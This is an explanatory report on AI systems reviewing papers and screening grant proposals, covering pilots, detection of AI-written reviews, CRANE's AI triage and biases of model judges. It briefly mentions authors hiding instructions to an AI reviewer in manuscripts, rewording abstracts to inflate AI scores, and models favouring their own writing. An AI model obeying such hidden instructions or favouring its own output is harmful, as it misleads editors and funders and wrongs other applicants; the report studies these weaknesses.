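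Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. In written comments about the pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

These answers show what people thought of the reviews, not whether the reviews were correct. Authors know their own work, so they can often tell when a reviewer has misread it. But if every reviewer misses an error, nobody is likely to report the omission in a survey. A long review full of specific references can also look thorough even when its central objection is wrong.

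Respondents also knew which review came from a model, and most had expected AI reviews to be useful. Human reviews came with scores that could get a paper rejected, while the AI review had none. Authors may have found criticism easier to appreciate without a score, which would help explain why they preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), a related study from the University of Texas at Austin, compares the factual accuracy of AI reviews as well as their usefulness.

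### A test with planted flaws

Biswas and colleagues tested whether the system could find known errors. They had a model plant 783 flaws in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with one flaw in each copy. They then compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted flaw.

| Where the flaw was | Caught with one prompt | Caught by the full system |
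|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All flaws | 43% | 64% |

Splitting the task into stages clearly helped, but the system still missed more than a third of the flaws. It did worst on flaws in significance, partly because the final review left out some that the system had already found. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of these flaws, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

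Some of the planted flaws may not have been worth catching. Two people checked a sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should identify, and they considered nine too minor to mention. The test also measures recall but not precision, so a review that finds the flaw gets full credit even if it also reports ten errors that don't exist. No human reviewers took the test, so it cannot show whether the system finds more errors than people do.

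Other evidence is less favourable. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that LLM reviewers missed errors, inflated scores and described figures that nobody had given them. When the researchers provided the figures, the models gave slightly higher scores and detected fewer errors.

### Undeclared AI reviews

Most AI reviewing is not labeled. A 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers found that 53% of reviewers used AI, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that the use of AI to write conference reviews almost doubled in a year.

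The best-known figure comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference that publishes its reviews. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) also reports that over half showed some AI involvement.

Emi estimates that the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 texts written without AI. The company also ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and it classified none as fully AI-generated. At the estimated error rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about eight of the roughly 76,000 reviews for 2026, even if people had written them all without AI. It therefore avoids the base-rate problem that produces many false alarms in content moderation.

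But the rate comes from the company and covers only the easier distinction. A reviewer might read the paper, write rough notes, and ask a chatbot to turn them into polished English. The result may look much like a review that a chatbot wrote from scratch, although the judgment is the reviewer's own. Emi gives no error rate for telling these two cases apart, though ICLR's rules treat them differently. Reviewers could use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content, but having an LLM write the whole review could violate the code of ethics.

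Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were using AI to judge papers as well as to write the reviews. That is plausible, since models tend to score papers generously. But the scores may also be higher because reviewers who use AI are more lenient, or because they know less about the subject and hesitate to reject a paper.

The organisers did not punish anyone based on a detector's result alone. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) announced that it would use detectors for triage and that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. According to its later retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could consider this when assessing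 a review's quality. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool.

ICLR was stricter with authors who cited papers that do not exist. Software compared the references with bibliographic databases, but it raised many false alarms, for example when authors translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore looked at a flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal. The ban on fake citations was easier to enforce than a rule about AI-written reviews because anyone can verify whether a publication exists.

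### What conferences and journals allow

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected the rules for reviewers at 111 leading venues in May 2026.

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | 63 AI conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI review | 1 | 1 |

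The two venues with their own AI reviewing are AAAI and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. AI conferences that partly allow reviewers to use AI mostly permit help with language. Medical journals are more concerned about confidentiality. Of the 18 that partly allow AI, 15 forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript, so they may use a model to polish a finished report but not to read the paper. For its pilot, AAAI had an agreement under which OpenAI kept none of the papers or reviews.

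It is unclear how much such rules change behaviour. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites evidence that AI-assisted writing by authors grew at a similar rate in journals with and without an AI policy. The policies may still have had some effect, since journals where AI use was a growing problem may have been more likely to adopt one. A ban on reviewers' use of AI is probably even harder to enforce, because reviewers work in private.

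### How AI reviews differ from human ones

Fichtl and colleagues also had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, in the versions the human reviewers had seen. The table includes the rank correlation between each model's scores and the average human scores. Rank correlation measures how closely two judges order the same cases, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

| Reviewer | Average score for accepted papers | Average score for rejected papers | Rank correlation with people | Average length in words |
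|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.18 | 3.65 | | 454 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.60 | 3,447 |
| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 2,579 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.02 | 1,893 |

GPT-5 gave the rejected papers a higher average score than people gave the accepted ones. If a conference applied its usual threshold to GPT-5's scores, it would accept nearly everything. The conference could correct for this by raising the threshold, because GPT-5 ranked the papers somewhat as people did. No threshold would work for Qwen3 or Llama 4 Scout, because their scores were almost the same for good and bad papers.

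The comparison favours people because human scores helped determine which papers the conference accepted. All three models are also much less capable than the best now available, so the results are better evidence of typical weaknesses than of what a current model can do.

GPT-5 did better at finding specific problems. Its reviews covered 52% of all the weaknesses the human reviewers raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. But GPT-5 listed a median of 36 weaknesses per review, while human reviewers listed 11. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of weaknesses, GPT-5's advantage largely disappeared.

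GPT-5 caught serious problems more often than minor ones, but it missed over half of those that the researchers' software classed as essential. It also raised many points that no human had mentioned, and an author or editor would have to work out which were right. For papers in *Nature Communications*, both models and people overlapped less with human reviewers, so disagreement with a human reviewer doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong.

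The researchers then asked GPT-5 to grade the reviews. It gave its own reviews of the ICLR papers an average of 6.7 out of 7 and the human reviews 3.5. The model's grades were a poor substitute for an expert's, as in the Polish law exam, where GPT-4o gave high marks to failing judgments.

The latest AI reviewers have a new tendency to draw their criticism from the appendix, according to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), which examined reviews of conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. This could be useful where human reviewers skip the appendix, but it could also bury a problem with the main argument under complaints about supplementary details. Authors can try to influence an AI review by hiding instructions to the model in the manuscript.

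### Randomised trials of AI help

A model can also help human reviewers improve their reports. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. The system pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers decided whether to change anything.

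The published paper, *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*, reports that 27% of reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews, adopting over 12,000 suggestions in total. The conference's summary, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, reports that reviews became more specific and easier to act on. The feedback group included reviewers who ignored the advice, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger than the group's average. More specific reviews are easier for authors to answer but can still be wrong.

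Two experiments in 2026 tested what happens when reviewers can consult a model about the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the machine learning conference ICML randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to either a conservative or a permissive policy on LLM use. For 940 papers, the researchers could compare reviews from both groups. The random assignment removes the doubt about Emi's finding. The study's main measures are the paper's score, the reviewer's confidence, the review's length and an area chair's rating of the review's quality. None of these directly measures whether the review was correct.

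NeurIPS, another large AI conference, designed its experiment to compare reviews written with no AI help, with open-ended help and with more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing what help, if any, the reviewer had, which avoids one weakness of the AAAI survey.

### Checking a proof and judging a paper

Software can give a much stronger guarantee that a mathematical proof is correct than any reviewer can. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small core program then uses fixed rules to check whether each step follows from definitions, axioms and results it has already checked. It rejects the proof if any step fails, and it gives the same answer every time. Readers don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, which matters when the writer is an AI model.

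The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

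People still had to check that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof did not rely on an extra assumption. This is far less work than reading the proof, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. The statement is that all zeros of a certain function, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of 1/2.

Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, provided the whole proof is written in Lean. A model's opinion that a paper is sound offers no such guarantee. The AAAI system caught 76% of the planted correctness errors. Suppose one paper in five contains a serious error, and a system with this catch rate never raises a false alarm. About 6% of the papers in which it finds nothing wrong would still contain an error, and the reviews would not show which ones.

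But a Lean check doesn't show whether a theorem is important. The Riemann hypothesis matters because mathematicians spent more than 160 years working out what would follow from it, and few submissions have that kind of history. And a correct proof passes whether or not people can learn from it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version, less than a hundredth as long as the original.

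STOC's committee could use a proof checker to confirm that a submission is correct, but it would still have to choose among hundreds of correct papers, and AI tools are likely to produce many more. Most papers in other fields depend on experiments, and a proof checker such as Lean cannot determine whether the data support the conclusion, which is often the point in doubt. A checker would be even less useful for grant proposals, because the research has not been done yet.

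## Can a model choose which research gets funded?

A model can sort research proposals better than chance, but a funder that lets it reject many of them will probably lose a good share of the ones that experts would have ranked highest. DOGE used ChatGPT to cancel existing humanities grants. Research funders are considering using models earlier, to decide whether anyone should read a new proposal in full. A British network did this in 2026 and then had to redo its review.

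### CRANE rejects half its applications

CRANE, a network of cybersecurity researchers, is funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. In June 2026, CRANE invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months. Its *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* lists a budget of about £580,000 and a maximum award of £50,000, enough for 11 projects of that size.

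In the full call document, CRANE (2026) listed seven criteria: fit to the call, research quality and novelty, the importance of the threat, deliverability, outputs, value for money, and responsible research. It told applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would decide the final ranking.

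On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any person read them. Applicants had received some warning, but CRANE had also said that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against the criteria, so most applicants probably expected the tool to assist human assessors. The tool was supposed to triage applications, but it made the decision on the rejected half, which had no accountable reviewer and which the panel never ranked.

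CRANE did not name the tool in the call document or explain how it would use seven criteria to reject a proposal. A model can plausibly check whether a proposal is about cybersecurity. Novelty and importance are harder to judge, and they drew the most complaints in the AAAI pilot.

A first look by a person would have taken little time. CRANE capped proposals at 4,000 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. One person could have read 100 proposals of that length in 27 hours, though a proper review takes longer.

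After protests from academics, CRANE agreed to review all applications again, including those the tool had let through, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). That report appeared on 5 October, and CRANE had planned for the projects to start between October and December.

### How closely models match expert reviewers

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test on 2,267 real applications from four 2023 UKRI calls, two in social science and two in engineering and physical sciences. UKRI also supplied the original reviewer and panel scores. Reviewers had scored individual proposals from 1 to 6. Panel members had scored the shortlisted proposals from 0 to 10 after seeing the reviewers' scores and comments.

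UKRI required the researchers to work in a secure system without internet access, which ruled out commercial chatbots. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. They gave the models the funder's criteria and the vision and approach sections of each proposal. The largest Gemma model did best. It scored each proposal ten times, with slightly different prompts, and the researchers averaged the scores.

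The model's raw scores were a poor guide to quality. In one engineering call, the model's average score was 4.70, compared with 4.37 for the reviewers, and its scores varied only about a third as much. The researchers therefore used rank correlation to test whether the model and the reviewers put the proposals in a similar order.

| Comparison | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Best model and the experts' average | 0.26 | 0.17 |
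| Best model and one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert and another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model did somewhat worse than a human reviewer, scoring 0.19 against 0.24. The 0.26 does not show that the model beats a reviewer, because it measures agreement with an average. An average is easier to match than one person's score, since individual quirks partly cancel out. The model was much further behind a panel member, perhaps partly because panel members had all seen the same reviews and the model had not.

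Thelwall and colleagues calculate that, given two proposals, the model would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model was not given the sections on the team, the budget or ethics, and might have done better with them.

These models are also far smaller than the best ones now available, and size seems to matter, because the smallest Gemma model did much worse than the largest. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar average correlation of 0.22 for medium-sized models on Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994.

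Other evidence suggests a higher correlation is possible. Thelwall and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues of proposals to a single physics facility. Its correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. Such proposals are probably more alike than those in an open engineering call, which may make them easier to rank. GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.60 on conference papers, though a finished paper gives a judge more information than a proposal does.

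### What it costs to reject half

A correlation of 0.26 is hard to interpret, so it helps to work out what would happen if a funder used such a model to reject half of its applications, as CRANE did. Suppose that the model's scores and the experts' average scores both follow a bell curve and are jointly normal, with correlation r. The share of the experts' top tenth that ends up in the model's lower half is

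share lost = 10 × ∫ Φ(−r × y / √(1 − r²)) × φ(y) dy, for y from 1.28 to infinity

Here y is the experts' score, φ is the bell curve, Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, and 1.28 is where the top tenth begins. The formula requires an ordinary correlation (0.27), which is slightly higher than the rank correlation (0.26).

The same method can show how well people would do. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumptions that the experts' average comes from three reviewers and that all reviewers agree with each other as much as those in the study did.

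| How the funder chooses which half to reject | Share of the experts' top tenth rejected |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 50% |
| Best model, judged by panel scores | 38% |
| Best model, judged by reviewers' scores | 31% |
| One more human reviewer | 26% |
| The average of three more human reviewers | 16% |

With 200 applications, the experts' top tenth is 20 proposals. The model would reject about six of these before anyone read them, a human reviewer working alone would reject about five, and a lottery would reject ten. The 38% figure is less certain than the 31% figure because panels scored only shortlisted proposals, which differ less in quality than the full set of applications.

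So the model misses many good proposals, but largely because experts agree so little. That weakens one objection to CRANE's triage, since a single hurried reader might have done little better. It does not justify the triage, because funders normally use several reviewers to allow for such disagreement. Different reviewers also have different blind spots, whereas a model biased against some kind of proposal may reject it in every round.

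A better model would reduce the loss. If one matched grant reviewers as closely as GPT-5 matched paper reviewers, it would reject about 9% of the proposals that experts rank in the top tenth. A model could do little better than that. Three reviewers typically disagree so much that even a model that perfectly predicted the consensus of a very large group of experts would correlate at only about 0.7 with the three reviewers' average.

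These figures are calculated as if the experts were right, but nobody knows which proposals deserved the money. Thelwall and colleagues point out that even judging proposals by their results would be unfair, since a good idea can fail for reasons no one could have foreseen. They also suspect that experts are more likely than models to take account of an emerging problem, such as a new virus. If they are right, agreement with experts on ordinary proposals is weak evidence of how a model would rate unusual ones.

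A funder could also lose fewer strong applications by using the same model to reject only the bottom sixth. It would then lose about 7% of the applications that experts placed in the top tenth, instead of 31%. The La Caixa Foundation, a Spanish non-profit that gives €145 million a year to research, does something similar. According to Science|Business, its specially trained model flagged about one in six applications to a biomedical call for rejection, and two people then checked whether each rejection was fair.

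Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a news story, gives figures for one funding round. The software flagged 122 of 714 applications, and human reviewers put 46 of them back. The foundation then sent 638 proposals to specialist reviewers and funded 34, or about 5%. If the 46 had an average chance, two or three of them would have won a grant, though the true number is probably lower because the software had ranked them as weak. The human check may therefore have saved only a few winners, but it also meant that a person read every rejected application. Because of the check, the specialists had only 76 fewer proposals to review, about 11% of the total, rather than 122 fewer.

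Thelwall and colleagues conclude that models are too weak to replace experts at the panel stage but might replace one of several reviewers, provide a second opinion or help find the weakest proposals. They add that a funder might, in exceptional cases, let a model decide alone where grants are too small to justify the experts' time. CRANE's grants were fairly small, so this argument might have applied to them, but CRANE had told its applicants that people would judge their work.

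### Where funders draw the line

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, rules out even the more modest uses. Its guidelines for reviewers, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), require confidentiality, so reviewers may not upload any part of a proposal to an outside tool such as ChatGPT. The guidelines also prohibit delegation, so reviewers may not ask a model to understand or evaluate a proposal, even if the model runs on their own computer and shares nothing.

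A reviewer therefore may not read a model's summary in place of the proposal, or ask a model whether the idea is new. Reviewers may use AI to look up information on the topic. They may also use it to polish or translate their own reports, provided that they don't reveal the proposal or ask for arguments. They may have a secure tool expand their bullet points into paragraphs, although the ERC prefers to receive the bullet points.

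The secure system that Thelwall and colleagues used would satisfy the confidentiality principle but not the non-delegation principle. Better models would not change this, because the ERC objects to the delegation itself. One drawback of the rule is that it also forbids a reviewer who has read the whole proposal from asking a model what he or she missed. It is also as hard to enforce as journals' bans.

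UKRI is more willing to experiment. It wants to cut the time it takes to process grants by at least 50% by 2031, a target at which the organisation "gulped", its chief executive Ian Chapman told MPs, according to Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*. In September 2026, UKRI announced eight measures, to begin in October:

- managing demand where it expects many applications, for example with caps
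- making larger and longer grants for government priorities
- giving programme directors more freedom to choose how to assess applications
- interviewing applicants for higher-risk awards
- having applicants review each other's proposals more often
- testing a first sorting by its own staff, who could reject applications
- trying scores that balance excellence against the strategic aims of a call
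- exploring AI-assisted assessment

The AI measure starts with a retrospective trial, which will compare a model's conclusions about past applications with UKRI's decisions. This is a sensible start because no applicant can lose a grant. But, as with court rulings, agreement with past decisions does not show that a model judges well. Funders also publish lists of the projects they fund, and a model may recognise past winners from its training data. A fair trial would need applications from after the model's training ended.

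UKRI also promises to maintain "the centrality of human judgment to funding decisions". This wording is loose enough that CRANE could have argued its process complied, since a human panel would still choose the winners. A rule requiring at least one person to read each proposal before it is rejected would have stopped CRANE's triage but allowed La Caixa's.

Funders elsewhere are considering similar changes. *Research evaluation in the era of AI*, a joint report by Science Europe and the ERC, summarises a workshop held in Brussels on 17–18 September 2026, a week before the news about CRANE. More than 40 funding and research organisations took part, and 20 said they were using or exploring ways to manage demand, such as caps and limits on resubmission. Some were exploring lotteries, review by applicants and AI-assisted screening. The organisations wanted common standards for AI in evaluation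 but had not yet agreed on any.

### When AI writes the proposals too

Funders are considering AI partly because they receive many more applications than before. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, the increases in one analysis ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

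Wilsdon, who directs the institute and co-wrote the analysis, attributes much of the rise to generative AI because the rise began soon after ChatGPT's launch. But applicants to both schemes could use the same chatbots, so AI alone cannot explain why one grew ten times as much as the other. Salmon adds that money has become tighter in the UK, which puts more pressure on researchers to apply.

Wilsdon also expects reviewers to use the same AI tools as applicants. This could create a loop in which proposals gain at each step by resembling past winners, whether or not the research is good. A researcher uses a model to write a proposal that reads like successful ones, and it gets a high score from a similar model, which the funder chose because it agrees with past decisions. Other applicants can run the same kind of model themselves and revise their text until the score goes up. The winning proposals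 then become examples for the next round.

There is evidence for the first part of this argument. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards at the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. The study linked the use of language models to less original ideas that often repeated earlier projects. This does not show that AI judges prefer such proposals, so the second part remains a plausible prediction. UKRI could test it in its retrospective trial by checking whether a model gives unusual proposals lower scores than the experts did. It would need recent applications, because the 2023 calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied came early in the spread of AI writing tools.

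Human panels can also favour what is already established. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary projects on AI-driven news. One studies a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other concerns a language with few speakers, for which nobody has built a dataset. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always do so, the lack of earlier research keeps the smaller language poorly studied. A model trained on those panels' decisions would learn the same preference, and banning the model would not remove it from the panels. Trattner and LaRosa want funders to support the work that turns a good question into a competitive application.

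Wilsdon and a co-author, Rees, suggest paying less attention to the written proposal and more to the researchers and their earlier work, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. They would let AI compare candidates' publications, collaborations and careers to draw up a shortlist. It is harder to fake a ten-year record with a chatbot than to polish a proposal. But this approach would reward people who resemble past winners, so it would do little for young researchers or people entering a new field.

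Under distributed peer review, applicants review each other's proposals. If 200 people apply and each proposal needs five reviews, each applicant reviews five proposals. When the number of applications doubles, so does the number of reviewers, which solves the shortage that makes AI triage attractive. But applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals. One British scheme threatens to reject the application of anyone who gives consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores, according to its *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*. That may deter sabotage, but it may not stop busy applicants from asking a chatbot to write their five reviews, in which case AI would again be judging the proposals.

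A lottery breaks the loop more reliably because polished writing cannot improve an applicant's chances in a random draw. Funders that use one usually let reviewers remove the weak proposals first and then draw among the rest. The 50% in the table assumes a draw among all applications, so it exaggerates the damage. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model could replace some of these lotteries, since its choices would agree with experts more often. But a model that undervalues a researcher's work may reject it every time, while a lottery would give that researcher the same chance each year.

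Lotteries work less well when AI makes proposals easier to write, because each extra application is another chance to win. A funder can limit this with a cap, such as CRANE's rule that each member could lead only one proposal. UKRI has also capped applications from institutions, and for one doctoral training award it let each institution lead only one. Salmon notes that such caps shift selection to universities, and that an earlier review of funding practices found anecdotal evidence that some universities are less experienced at it. A university with 30 candidates for one place might also use a model to choose between them, and the funder might not find out.

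## What errors do model judges make, and why do they repeat?

A model's verdict can depend on things irrelevant to the merits of a case, such as which of two documents comes first. Some of these biases are smaller in newer models. A more lasting problem is that a model has the same weaknesses in every case it judges. Models from different companies also share many of these weaknesses, so a second model often repeats the first one's mistake.

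### Five biases

To test for order bias, researchers show a model two answers and ask which is better, then swap their order and ask again. A model with no order bias should choose each position half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models this way in March and April 2026. The table shows results for seven of them, along with their scores on a second test of 350 pairs. In each of those pairs, one answer is objectively correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

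| Model | Released | How often the favoured position won | How often the model chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 50.2% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 50.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 54.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 55.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 58.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 62.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 69.2% | 64.5% |

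The most biased models were small and cheap. But newer models don't always show less order bias, and in these three OpenAI models it rose with newer releases. The researchers switched off the reasoning that GPT-5.4 and several other models can do before answering, so these models may do better in ordinary use.

Swapping the order of the two items in a pair changed a typical model's verdict on 9% of pairs in the first test and 17% in the harder second test. Earlier studies had found rates of 25–50%. An institution can protect itself by having the model judge each pair in both orders and having a person review any case where the verdict changes, though this doubles the cost. A court could run the same check by swapping the order of the two sides' briefs.

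Length bias seems to have shrunk the most. Studies from 2023 attributed 20–40% of the variation in verdicts to length and style. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much longer an answer was and whether it won (below 0.011 for all 21 models). But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested still favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that can also read images were even more vulnerable to padding than to order.

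Style can affect a model judge's scores as much as substance. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that rewording a paper's abstract without changing the science could raise ratings by 0.88 points out of 10 with one recent model and 1.31 with another. GPT-5's average scores for accepted and rejected conference papers, described earlier, were only 0.88 points apart. Gal tested smaller versions of recent models, so the best models may be less affected. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites another study in which rewriting papers raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points.

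Models also tend to favour their own writing, a bias known as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning because it can directly undermine an evaluation. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better, which makes the bias hard to measure.

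Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations. The models favoured job applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality, with a bias of 67–82%. *Judging the Judges* found that models did not always favour their own family. Where this bias exists, an applicant who writes with the same model the funder uses has an advantage. There is no clear evidence that newer models have less of this bias.

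The last of the five is sensitivity to the wording of the rubric. Gu and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt can make a model's output unstable. Dussert gave four models, all small enough to run on a laptop, a checklist of questions about whether a text met legal requirements. Changing the order of the questions cut one model's agreement with the reference answers by up to 25 percentage points.

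Larger models may be less sensitive to how their instructions are worded. When Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reworded the instructions for nine large models, the accuracy of their majority vote barely changed, from 72.0% to 72.5%. But individual verdicts can change even when overall accuracy barely does, and applicants care about the verdict in their own case.

A model should respond to changes in wording that alter the meaning of a question. It should say yes more often when asked whether a grant relates "at all" to a subject than when asked whether the subject is the grant's main purpose. It makes an error when it gives different verdicts for two wordings that mean the same thing. It is harder to say what counts as an error when a term in the rubric has several legitimate meanings.

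### The same wrong answer every time

A consistent judge gives the same verdict each time it sees the same case, but that verdict can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though it had the worst order bias and chose the correct answer only 64.5% of the time. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. GPT-4o was also consistent but wrong when it gave high marks to all three failing judgments in the Polish law exam.

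Consistency is also easy to increase. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output. According to earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite, models repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a system look more reliable without making it more accurate.

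Another common technique is to run the model several times and take the majority verdict. If a model gives the right answer to a case in 70% of runs, the majority of 15 runs will be right about 95% of the time. But if the model is right in only 30% of runs, the majority will be wrong about 95% of the time. Repetition reduces random variation and leaves the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

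So an institution that sends an appeal back to the same model with the same file will usually get the same mistake again. But consistent errors are also easier for testers to find. If a model always undervalues a certain kind of proposal, a few dozen test cases should reveal it, whereas the errors of a panel whose members change every year may show no clear pattern.

Tests of a model judge have to resemble the real cases it will decide. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models at matching people's preferences between chatbot answers, but close to last at picking the objectively correct answer. A good result on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge grant applications or legal briefs.

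### When the provider updates the model

Many institutions send each case to a model hosted on a provider's servers. Norman and colleagues warn that providers change these models, sometimes without announcing it. They describe their results as a five-week snapshot and call for studies that follow the same models for longer.

Differences between named versions suggest that an update can improve a model in some ways and make it worse in others. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models got better at choosing the correct answer but more biased by order. GPT-4.1 also did much worse than the older GPT-4o in the car accident experiment.

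Even a small shift in scores can be unfair if it happens in the middle of a funding round. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and applications need a 7 to go forward, about 16% will pass. If an update then raises the average by a quarter of a point, about 31% will pass, so applicants whose files the model reads after the update have nearly twice the chance. The small shift has a large effect because the scores are close together, as the model's scores were in the UK grant study.

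As a precaution, an institution can use one fixed version of the model for the whole round. If the provider withdraws that version, the institution can judge every application again with the replacement. It can also keep a set of test cases and rerun them regularly to catch unannounced changes. Dussert uses "compliance fiction" to mean the assumption that a system that passed a test once will keep complying with the rules.

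### When reviewers err together

Institutions often use several reviewers so that one person's mistake does not decide the outcome. Suppose that three reviewers each err in 20% of cases and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel is therefore wrong in 10.4% of cases, about half as often as one reviewer. But if the three reviewers are copies of one model and make the same errors, the panel is wrong as often as the model, in 20% of cases.

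Different models make some of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Some of this overlap is natural because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

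Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. One likely reason is that accurate models avoid the easy mistakes, which differ from model to model, and their remaining errors are on questions that mislead all of them. If so, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them.

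Kohli worked out how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. The nine models, from seven developers, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

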